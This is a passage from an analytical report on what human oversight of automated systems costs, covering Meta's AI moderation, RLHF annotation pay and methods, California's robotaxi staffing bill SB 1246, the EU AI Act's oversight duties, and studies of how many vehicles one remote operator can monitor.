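Telling which is happening would require the models' error rates for each language and type of content when Meta switched. Meta must already have these figures if it follows its own rule. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated tools by language, but those figures are of little use here without the accuracy of the people the tools replaced. The fairest comparison would give the same random sample of posts to the models and the moderators, then have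 experts review the decisions with no time limit and without knowing whether a model or a person made each one. The sample should include posts that nobody flagged, because otherwise violations that both the models and the moderators missed would not be counted.

It would also help if Meta published the share of successful appeals by language, starting from before the switch. A rise would suggest that the models make more wrongful removals. A fall could mean that they make fewer, but it could also mean that reviewers have stopped granting appeals or have less time to read them.

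Staffing records could show what Meta did with the time it saved. Burne (2026), in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*, reports a former trainer's view that human reviewers remain essential. Meta agrees, at least for the most serious decisions. If Meta means this, the remaining reviewers should now have more time for each difficult case. Employees' accounts of skeleton teams suggest otherwise, but they come from only a few people. Meta could easily resolve this by publishing the number of reviewers and the average time they spend on each case, before and after the change.

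## Observed practice: annotation and human feedback

A moderator's decision determines what happens to one post. If the platform later trains a model on that decision, it also affects how the model judges millions of other posts. Annotators' work has nearly all its effect through such training. Their employer pays for each judgement once and can use it for as long as the model runs, so a pay rise matters much less than it does for moderators or remote agents.

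### How human judgements enter a model

A language model first learns from a vast amount of text, which makes it good at continuing a passage but not at answering questions helpfully. A developer then pays people to write good answers to sample questions and trains the model to imitate those answers. Because people can compare answers faster than they can write them, the developer also shows annotators two answers to the same question and asks which is better.

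In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Equal scores from the reward model mean that an annotator is equally likely to prefer either answer. If three quarters of annotators prefer one answer, training pushes its score to about 1.1 above the other's. The developer then has the main model answer many new questions, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A more recent method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the main model to favour the answers annotators chose.

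With either method, annotators and their biases influence far more answers than the annotators read. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of verbosity, which models tend to pick up when developers train them to match labellers' average preferences.

People also test models before release. Some grade answers to a fixed set of questions, and others do red-teaming, trying to provoke a model into doing something harmful. This is oversight in the sense that people find bad behaviour and the developer can correct it. But the annotators don't decide whether the developer releases the model, and they can't stop it afterwards. Some rate real users' conversations with a chatbot, but only after the user has read the answer.

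### Spreading the cost over use

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 comparisons that take six minutes each. That is 10,000 hours of work, which costs $50,000 at $5 an hour and $400,000 at $40. If the finished model gives a billion answers, the comparisons cost 0.005 cents per answer at the lower wage and 0.04 cents at the higher one.

Having people review all one billion answers would cost $170 million at the 17 cents per decision estimated earlier for a Kenyan moderator, and $540 million at the American moderator's 54 cents. Offshore labour would therefore save a developer $370 million on reviewing every answer, compared with $350,000 on buying labels, even though the labelling example assumes a much wider gap in hourly rates.

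Labelling costs *Nhw*/*Q* per answer, where *N* is the number of labels, *h* is the hours each label takes, *w* is the hourly rate, and *Q* is the number of answers the model gives. This cost falls as more people use the model, whereas the cost per answer of reviewing a fixed share of its answers stays the same.

The labels are also cheap compared with the computing that goes into a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, distinguish the final training runs, which produce the released models, from the total computing a company buys for research and development. They used share-offering documents from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

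| Company and period | R&D computing | Final training runs | $400,000 as a share of R&D computing | $400,000 as a share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 0.28% | 1.3% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 0.19% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | About $480 million | 0.008% | 0.08% |

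At $5 an hour, the shares would be an eighth as large. Budgets have also grown since then. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than the $8.945 billion EconoTimes reported for the first half of the year in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third-quarter total covers the whole company, not only training, but at that rate Anthropic spends $400,000 in a little over five minutes.

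Developers can reuse labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that finding a good training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing of the final few runs. The team that built Tülu 3, an open model, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations. Each experiment needs additional computing, but many can share a dataset. Labels do go out of date, because a strong model doesn't learn much from comparisons between a weak model's answers.

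The largest developers buy far more than 100,000 comparisons. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment company's blog post, cites Time magazine as reporting that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data. The figure is second-hand, but if it is about right, it is 2,500 times the higher bill in the example and a fifth of what OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024. At $40 an hour, it would buy 25 million hours of work, and buying the same hours at $5 each would save $875 million. If developers still pay high rates despite that potential saving, they presumably think cheaper workers can't do the same job.

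Annotation is affordable partly because it is a small part of the human work in a model. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the text used to train 64 models. For GPT-4, the estimate is 300 times the cost of the training run. Developers almost never pay for that writing. They can afford to pay annotators generously, but they couldn't pay everyone whose work the model learned from as well.

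### From generalists to specialists

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 of the people who trained its chatbot, Grok. They made up a third of its annotation team, according to The Week (2025). xAI told them by email that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". At the same time, it announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) gives the pay for xAI's tutors as $45 to $100 an hour.

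By October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour to train and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Pay varies greatly within the industry. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

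A job board gives a broader picture. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour across 49 platforms on December 5, 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the site compares each platform's median rate for the same type of work:

| Type of work | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
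| Law, medicine and finance, all countries | $300 (Surge AI) | $12 (Welo Data) |
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $300 (Surge AI) | $24 (Volga Partners) |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

The site attributes part of the 25-fold gap in the first row to platforms hiring in different countries. But a 12.5-fold gap remains among jobs open to Americans, so location can't explain all of it. Some of the rest must come from comparing different jobs, since a category that covers law, medicine and finance can include both surgeons and bookkeepers.

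These are advertised rates, and workers may receive less. The site earns referral fees, so it has a reason to make the work look attractive. Its listings also probably miss much of the lowest-paid annotation work, because an outsourcing firm hiring for an office in Nairobi has little need for an international job board. Low-paid work may therefore continue alongside the market for well-paid annotators that these figures show.

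### Why not hire more cheap annotators?

A developer with $400,000 to spend on 10,000 comparisons could buy either one $40 judgement or up to eight $5 judgements for each. The better choice depends on the kind of mistakes annotators make.

In one Anthropic dataset, annotators agreed on 63% of comparisons, according to Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*. If each annotator picks the better answer with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree with probability

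*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

This is about 63% when *q* is 75%. A majority vote among seven such annotators would be right 93% of the time and would cost $350,000 at $5 an hour. A single $40 annotator would have to beat 93% to be worth hiring instead, so for ordinary questions the cheap vote is hard to beat. (The sum treats every disagreement as a mistake, although two sensible people can prefer different answers.)

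The result depends heavily on annotators' mistakes being independent. If a chatbot invents a plausible legal precedent, seven people without legal training may all prefer that answer, and adding another seven won't help. One lawyer could catch the error. This is probably the main reason for the move to specialists. As models stop making mistakes that anyone can see, cheap general labour can't find the mistakes that remain, however many workers are hired.

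科技迷M (2026) writes in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") that models can learn to code by trial and error because a computer can test whether a program runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

Written grading criteria let an expert's expensive time cover many more attempts. Suppose a lawyer earning $400 an hour spends three hours writing the criteria for one question, and a model then uses them to grade 1,000 attempts during training. The lawyer's work costs $1,200, or $1.20 per attempt. If the lawyer graded the attempts instead, at six minutes each, the work would cost $40,000.

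Mercor, one of the biggest suppliers of this work, started in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers outside the United States. It reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025 and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients.

Better pay has not brought workers job security or much information about their projects. 科技迷M describes a worker, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost a marketing career largely to AI and then joined a Mercor project to write model answers and criteria. She liked the work and the pay, but nobody told her who the client was or what the project was for. The Kenyan labellers on Remotasks similarly didn't know they were working for Scale AI. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled.

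### Will developers pay more when the judgement is worth it?

AI developers will clearly pay more for human feedback in some cases. A company that pays a lawyer $400 an hour has chosen not to spend the same money on dozens of general annotators. But the lawyer does different work, so the growth of the expert market doesn't show how developers would respond if the same work became more expensive.

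The xAI cuts show that developers also stop paying for annotation. The company had added about 700 people to its annotation team since February 2025 and dismissed about 500 in a single day in September. Nothing suggests that their pay had risen. xAI apparently decided that general judgements were no longer worth what it paid for them, and a pay rise would only have brought that decision forward. Specialist jobs may also be at risk. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026), a thinly sourced article, reports that xAI paused hiring for its specialist team in June 2026.

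Red-teaming is the annotation work closest to oversight, because its purpose is to find harmful behaviour before release. Among jobs open to Americans, its median advertised rate is $90 an hour, the same as for mathematics and science. So developers don't seem to treat safety testing as a job for their cheapest workers. But the hourly rate doesn't show how many hours of testing they pay for, which could still be far too few.

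### When a model does the ranking

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, an influential form of AI feedback. The developer writes a list of principles, and a model uses them to decide which of two answers is better. These choices then train a reward model in the same way as human choices. Anthropic used AI feedback to make its model less harmful but still used human comparisons to make it more helpful. In 2023, Google researchers compared models trained on equal numbers of human and AI labels. Because AI labels are so much cheaper, comparing equal numbers doesn't show which kind is the better purchase.

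Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic feedback data at equal cost. They estimated that a human comparison cost about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. A synthetic one, in which one model writes the conversation and another picks the better answer, cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. They trained three small open models on each kind of data at budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also at $13,000 for human data. A separate AI judge compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

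At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which adding more helped little and sometimes did harm. Human data kept improving the models. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summaries. Small amounts of human data could make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference 41% of the time before training, 20% after $300 of human data and 53% after $15,600.

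Wages could affect the choice between human and synthetic data at these budgets. If human comparisons cost 13 cents instead of $1.30, the $13,000 dataset would cost $1,300, close to the largest synthetic budget, and a researcher with that much to spend might well choose people. For a company like OpenAI, both sums are trivial. Once additional synthetic data stops helping, such a company will pay almost any plausible wage for human data that improves the model.

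The human and synthetic datasets contain different questions and answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the quality of the labels. Part of the synthetic data's advantage may come from giving the model better answers to imitate, regardless of who ranked them. One widely used source of human data also did much worse than another, even after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted it to relevant topics. A developer can therefore pay the full price of human annotation and still get poor data.

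Because an AI judge graded the results, Banerjee and colleagues also checked the judge against people. Two of them independently compared 50 pairs of answers for each task:

| Who is compared | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| The AI judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
| The AI judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with each other, although 50 pairs are too few to distinguish most of these percentages. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so 60% agreement on summaries is a low standard for a model to meet. Weak human performance also made the AI easier to justify when Meta compared its models with hurried moderators.

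The largest developers don't seem to publish how much of their feedback now comes from people rather than models, but their spending suggests that they use both. In 2025, xAI described its specialist tutors as adding "huge value", and recruiters were still looking for lawyers and doctors in late 2026. Feedback based on written criteria can also involve both, because a professional decides what counts as a good answer and a model can do the grading. AI feedback then replaces the time people spend ranking answers and makes their time writing criteria more valuable.

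### Training data and live checks

A developer that pays $400 an hour for training data may not pay the same rate for checks on a deployed system. Better data improves the product, and the developer can charge for the improvement, while a live check mainly prevents harm, much of which may fall on other people. The lawyer's three hours can also improve every answer the model gives about contracts. But a lawyer who spends six minutes checking a live answer adds $40 to the cost of that one answer, which few chatbot subscriptions could cover.

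Better training may lead companies to buy fewer live checks, since each check then catches fewer errors. Users may be no worse off. Suppose specialists' feedback cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.2%, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. The original model with a reviewer lets through 20 errors per 10,000 answers, as does the better-trained model without one. But this holds only if the developer has measured the error rate correctly, and without live checks it has fewer ways to verify that measurement.

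## Cases in which law or labour action threatened to raise the cost

In 2026, California legislators came close to imposing a large increase in labour costs on driverless taxi companies. Their bill would have dictated where remote workers are based and how many a company must keep on duty. The law the governor signed in September sets neither requirement for Waymo's agents.

### How California's SB 1246 changed

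Senator Dave Cortese introduced the bill on February 19, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1246* (2026), the same month Waymo told Congress about its agents in the Philippines. The drafts covered remote assistants, remote drivers and local incident technicians, who go to a stopped car in person.

| Version | Remote staff per robotaxi | Who must be in the United States | Licence | Technicians |
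|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | One per three | Assistants, drivers and technicians | California | At the scene within 10 minutes |
| May 18 | One per five | Assistants, drivers and technicians | California | Sent at once, with a time limit set by the state |
| Signed September 30 | No ratio | Remote drivers | American, for remote drivers | Sent at once, with state guidelines on response times |

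The Senate passed the May version by 27 votes to 9. The staff of the Assembly's transportation committee then recommended removing the ratio and the California licence. The ratio was gone by the next hearing, on July 1. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), the staff analysis for that hearing, points out that the bill still defined "autonomous passenger service vehicle", the term used in the ratio, but no longer used it anywhere else.

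The July version of the bill required companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call and incident. The official digest of the signed law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), describes a weaker duty to maintain enough "communications capacity" for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That seems to mean network links rather than people, and a company with fewer agents has fewer sessions to support.

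The surviving location rule probably changes nothing. Among the companies in Markey's survey, only Tesla uses remote drivers, and they are already in the United States. Waymo's agents only give advice, so the rule doesn't cover them. The law's main labour requirement is for technicians near the cars, who couldn't do that work from Manila. The law takes effect on July 1, 2028.

The licence rule in the earlier drafts would have had a bigger effect than the location rule. People need to live in California to get a California licence, so Waymo would have had to replace or move its agents in Arizona and Michigan as well as those in the Philippines.

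Some of the early provisions would also have been expensive for the state. The California Highway Patrol expected to spend about $17 million a year on 61 new staff to certify technicians, approve the controls for moving a stopped car by hand and write training guidelines, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). That is about twice the $8 million a year that Waymo might pay to bring all its remote assistance to the United States. In May, Cortese dropped the certification programme and relaxed the ratio from one in three to one in five, the committee recorded.

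### The union, the industry and the committee staff

The California branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored the bill. The best evidence for the bill was a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

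Waymo's experience during a power cut is a good argument for having more agents available in an emergency. The company explained afterwards that many cars had asked agents for confirmation at traffic lights that were out, which created a backlog. If 1,000 cars ask for help at once and each request takes two minutes, 70 agents need about 29 minutes to answer them all, while 600 need a little over three. But a company can also prepare for a power cut by keeping staff on call or by changing the software so that cars cross these junctions without asking. Under a permanent staffing ratio, it would have to pay the extra 530 agents on ordinary days too.

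SEIU and Cortese defended the location rule on grounds of latency and knowledge of local traffic law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Markey's office makes the same two arguments. SEIU also argued, on grounds unrelated to safety, that the new jobs should be in the United States because driverless cars replace American drivers. The union has a further interest, since ride-hailing drivers compete with robotaxis. *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer*, an article by the local branch SEIU 1021, shows members of the California Gig Workers Union at a rally about driverless cars. A costly staffing rule would help those drivers even if it did nothing for safety, although this doesn't make the union wrong about the power cut.

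The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted the legislature to wait for new state regulations, which were approved in April 2026. Since July 1, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. A company can meet this kind of rule in the cheapest way available, which may be hiring more staff, improving scheduling or making cars that get stuck less often. But the rule covers calls from police and firefighters, and a company could answer all of those promptly while its agents answered the cars carelessly.

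Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objects that the ratio ignored how often cars request help. A fleet whose cars each request help once a day needs fewer agents than one whose cars request it every mile. The objection is strong if the aim is operational help, but weaker if the aim is oversight, because a company can reduce the number of requests by changing its software's threshold for making them, and outsiders can't see the request rate. Although a ratio is crude, an inspector can enforce it by counting people.

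In *No Driver, No Oversight?*, Senator Dave Cortese's office promised to end the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles. Waymo has roughly 40 cars for each agent on duty, but its agents don't monitor any of them. The study most often cited for the ratio also doesn't match how Waymo's agents work, because its participants watched simulated vehicles continuously. They supervised best with between five and seven vehicles, and those with only three tended to intervene needlessly, so the ratio in the March draft could have made supervision worse as well as more expensive. The Senate Committee on Transportation acknowledged in *SB 1246* (2026) that researchers have no agreed figure, with estimates ranging from two to 12 vehicles per person.

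The Assembly committee's staff noted that the same study found higher numbers of vehicles per person to be safe, and argued that a ratio based on today's cars would soon be out of date. They also said that remote assistants don't need an American licence because they don't drive. That reasoning applies less well to the school-bus case in Austin, where the agent had to recognise a signal with a specific legal meaning, than to a car that needs help getting round a rubbish lorry.

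None of these arguments is that companies can't afford American wages. Aurora, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox all registered opposition to the bill, but they already keep their remote assistants in the United States, so they must have been objecting mainly to the ratio, the California licence and the deadlines. Waymo, the only company known to use assistants abroad, isn't on the published lists of opponents, although it belongs to the industry association. A company might not want to tell legislators that it depends on cheap foreign labour, so its silence is only modest evidence that it doesn't.

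### What the ratio would have cost

At the May ratio of one person for every five cars, the 3,000 cars that Waymo had in February 2026 would need 600 people on duty. Filling those posts for all 168 hours of the week would take 100,800 hours of work. At $30 an hour, that would cost $3.02 million, or about $7.60 for each of that week's 400,000 rides. The next table repeats the calculation for other wages and for the March ratio.

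| Staffing | People on duty | Cost per ride at $12.50 an hour | At $30 | At $39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's, February 2026 | 70 | $0.37 | $0.88 | $1.15 |
| One per five cars | 600 | $3.15 | $7.56 | $9.83 |
| One per three cars | 1,000 | $5.25 | $12.60 | $16.38 |

Waymo's revenue is about $17 a ride, and staffing at the March ratio and $39 an hour would have used up nearly all of it. The number of people affects the cost much more than the wage does. Going from 70 people to 600 multiplies the cost by 8.6, while going from $12.50 an hour to $39 multiplies it by 3.1. Even if all 600 worked for $12.50 an hour, remote assistance would cost $3.15 a ride, nearly three times the cost of Waymo's present staffing at American rates.

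These figures are upper bounds, because not all the cars run at once. Waymo's cars drive roughly 200,000 hours a week, so on average about 1,190 are moving at any moment. If the ratio counted only those, meeting it would take 40,000 hours of work a week and cost $3.00 a ride at $30 an hour. Cars waiting for a passenger would probably count too, so the true figure is between $3.00 and $7.56. The bill also covered only cars in California, so Waymo would have paid this much per ride only there.

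Requiring overseers to work onshore costs much more when the law also sets a minimum staffing ratio. At Waymo's present staffing, moving the offshore work to the United States adds 39 cents a ride. With 600 people on duty, half of them in the Philippines, it adds $3.34. A company that had to meet the ratio but could hire anywhere would therefore have a far stronger reason to offshore the work than Waymo has now. Legislatures may have good reasons to require more overseers or local ones, but each requirement makes the other more expensive.

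The May ratio would have required between 40,000 and 100,800 hours of remote work a week for Waymo's robotaxis, between a fifth and a half of the hours that human drivers would need. That would have been a substantial expense, though Waymo might have been able to cover it with higher fares.

The extra assistants might not have done much checking. The committee's summary of the May text included no requirement that assistants watch the cars between requests, so a company could have complied by paying another 530 people to wait for requests. If they had monitored the driving instead, they could have caught errors that the software made confidently, which Waymo's current agents never see. That would have improved oversight, if people can stay alert while watching cars that almost never go wrong.

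The March text relied more on permits than on fines to enforce the ratio. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, so if a court had counted one violation per day, a company could have ignored the rule for $1.8 million a year, far less than the staff would cost. But three violations would have been grounds for the state to suspend the company's permit or reduce its fleet. In the signed law, the largest fine is $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, according to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA). That fine gives companies a reason to clear blocked roads quickly, but much less reason to check how well the cars drive.

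### Onshore rules for trucks, in Florida and through tax

Congress has considered a broader location rule than California's, but only for commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses. On May 22, 2026, the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill. It would require "all remote assistants, driverless operations dispatchers, and remote drivers" to be in the United States or its territories, as quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Unlike California's rule, it would therefore cover people who only give advice.

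*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes two other provisions that could raise labour costs. Time spent monitoring a driverless truck would count as driving time under the federal limits on truckers' hours, so a company might need more people to cover a day. A committee of unions, companies, police and safety groups would also recommend how many vehicles one person may be responsible for without reducing public safety. If the California figures are any guide, the second provision could matter far more to truck companies than the location rule, which Aurora, for one, already meets.

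The rule allows remote centres in US territories, which also leaves companies some room to save money. Wages in Puerto Rico are well below those on the mainland.

The bill is not law. Davis (2026) reported in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* on November 6 that the full House had never debated it and was unlikely to vote on it before the new Congress meets in January. Congress has kept the existing transport programmes going until December 11 without adopting the new rules for driverless trucks (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). The idea could return, because Rick Larsen, who is expected to chair the transportation committee from January, wants to start the 2027 negotiations from this bill. Davis opposes that because of how the bill funds roads, not because of remote workers.

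Since 2019, Florida has required remote human operators who supervise or perform the driving of a car through a teleoperation system to be physically present in the United States and hold an American licence. About half of Waymo's agents were in the Philippines when it opened its Miami service in January 2026, so the company presumably believes the rule doesn't cover advising a car. If so, Florida's experience provides little evidence of what happens when onshore rules raise costs. The effect of such a rule also depends on its definitions, because a company can keep its workers abroad if it designs the system so that they suggest a path and the car decides whether to take it.

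A tax on payments for foreign labour would apply to all kinds of offshore oversight, including moderation and annotation. In September 2025, Senator Bernie Moreno introduced the HIRE Act, which would put a 25% tax on payments to foreign companies and workers for services that benefit American consumers. It would also stop firms from deducting those payments from their taxable profits. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee and seems to have stalled there.

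Suppose an offshore hour costs $12.50. The 25% tax would raise that to $15.63. The firm would also lose the tax deduction, which normally returns about a fifth of what it spends if it pays 21% corporation tax. Spending $15.63 without the deduction is equivalent to spending $19.78 with it. The effective price of offshore labour would therefore rise by 58%, but an American hour at $39 would still cost nearly twice as much. Waymo would probably pay the tax, at about 11 cents a ride, and keep its Philippine centres. A platform already choosing between moderators and AI reviewers could choose AI instead, because the tax would make its offshore moderators more expensive, American moderators would still cost more, and software run in the United States would not be taxed.

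### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act regulate what overseers must be able to do. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design each one so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

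Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 fixes the overseers' pay or location, and Article 26 expressly preserves the user's freedom to organise its own resources. A bank could have reviewers in Manila check its credit decisions, provided that they knew enough and could overrule the system. The articles set no staffing ratio, but when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two reviewers cost twice as much as one, so any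 change in wages has twice the effect on the cost of each match.

The requirement that reviewers have "authority" may be the most demanding part of the Act's standard. GIZ's interviews described moderators who had 50 seconds per task and couldn't skip cases they didn't understand. If a company oversaw a high-risk system that way, it would be hard to argue that its reviewers had the authority and support to reject the system's output. Meeting the standard would mean giving them more time, and a reviewer who takes four times as long costs as much per case as one who earns four times the wage. Although the Act doesn't mention wages, it could therefore raise the cost of offshore oversight considerably if regulators enforce it strictly, but it will add very little if they accept a training certificate and a "reject" button as compliance.

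These duties barely apply to the work in the earlier examples. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control, but not ordinary content moderation. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. A different article, on the quality of training data, covers annotators.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even on the original timetable, companies would have only four months' experience of the duties, too little to show whether they hire more reviewers, give reviewers more time or stop using the systems.

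### Moderators in Nairobi, Accra and Berlin

None of the laws described above has yet forced a company to pay much more for human oversight. But content moderators' disputes have affected work already under way, and in Kenya they came with a pay rise.

Sama raised the pay of Facebook's moderators in Nairobi soon after TIME reported in February 2022 that they earned $1.50 an hour. That May, Daniel Motaung, a former moderator who had tried to organise his colleagues, sued Sama and Meta. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content. Majorel, a contractor based in Luxembourg, took over the work in Nairobi. More than 180 of Sama's moderators then sued, alleging that the dismissals were unlawful and that Majorel had been told not to hire them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it was a foreign company that didn't employ the moderators. In September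 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the cases against Meta could go ahead.

By April 2025, about 150 people in Accra, Ghana, were moderating Meta's content for Majorel, by then owned by the French company Teleperformance. The Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that these moderators also described psychological harm and were preparing legal action.

The work first stayed in Nairobi under another contractor, and at least some of it then appears to have moved to Ghana. This fits the finding from freelance markets that buyers of remote work switch countries much more readily than they buy less of it. It is impossible to tell whether the total amount of human review fell without knowing how many posts people reviewed in each place. AI has since taken over about half of Meta's human review requests worldwide, and Ghana's moderators are as exposed to this as Kenya's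 were.

Wages are unlikely to have driven the move out of Kenya. Doubling the pay of 200 moderators from $1.50 an hour would cost about $600,000 a year, which is trivial for Meta. Court rulings that make a client answerable for its contractor's workers could cost far more, by an amount that is hard to predict, and could set an example for other countries. A company trying to avoid that risk would leave Kenya even if Kenyan moderators offered to work for less. But pay, legal exposure, the contractor and the available software all changed within about three years, so the sequence of events can't show how much each mattered.

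In Berlin, TikTok had already planned job cuts when workers went on strike. It intended to close its trust and safety team there, about 150 people, and hand the work to AI and outside contractors. In July 2025, members of the team went on strike with the union ver.di, asking for severance pay of up to three years' salary and a longer notice period. TikTok went ahead with the cuts.

The strike can't have caused a decision that TikTok had already made. The strikers wanted to make dismissals more expensive, whereas a pay claim would have raised the cost of each hour of checking. High severance costs can protect human review for a while, because a company saves less by replacing its moderators. But they may also discourage it from hiring moderators directly, because a contractor's staff are easier to drop.

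## Experiments on what one reviewer can handle and whether pay helps

The study most often cited in California's debate over staffing ratios is an experiment by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). They asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven or nine simulated driverless cars on a screen, for 15 minutes at each fleet size. The participants only had to notice when a car needed help and assign it to a separate, hypothetical operator. They didn't drive or advise the cars themselves.

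*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes the set-up in more detail. Participants watched a video of each car, which sometimes stopped, usually for a good reason such as a red light. About once every ten minutes, each car also made a longer stop designed to tempt people to intervene, for example by staying put after the light turned green. Participants therefore faced one of these longer stops about every two minutes with five cars, or every 67 seconds with nine. The screen showed how long each car had been stationary and a text message giving its reason for stopping.

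As mentioned earlier, people monitored best with five to seven cars and intervened needlessly when they had only three. Their awareness of the situation peaked at five. The paper's abstract reports that people could handle temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says performance "dropped considerably". Both could be true, because with 24 participants even a fairly large drop may not be statistically significant.

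The participants also relied heavily on the cars' messages. They sent help 92% of the time when a car requested it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. The experiment therefore shows how many cars' messages a person can follow at once. It is much weaker evidence of whether people would catch a car that was about to run a red light, since that car would neither stop nor send a message.

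### Watching cars and answering requests

Waymo has roughly 40 cars for each agent on duty, far more than the five to seven in the experiment. But Waymo's agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, so each request takes an agent's attention only until it is answered.

*FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling groups of drones, describes a measure called fan-out, the largest number of machines one person can control. Researchers estimate it from how long a machine can work between interventions and how long each intervention takes. In its simplest form,

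fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

If a car needs help every ten minutes and each request takes 15 seconds, one person can serve 600 / 15 = 40 cars. That ratio is plausible for answering requests, though one person could not watch 40 cars drive. The formula overestimates capacity because it assumes that the agent is never idle and that two cars never ask at once. But on average, fewer than half of Waymo's cars are moving at a time, so there are only about 17 moving cars per agent.

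Agents who answer requests can still be overloaded. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) tested a workstation for this job and found that people reported slightly less awareness of the situation as their mental load rose. The paper suggests letting agents finish one request without attending to anything else, which is roughly how Waymo's dispatch system works. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) treats the maximum number of vehicles per operator as an open question.

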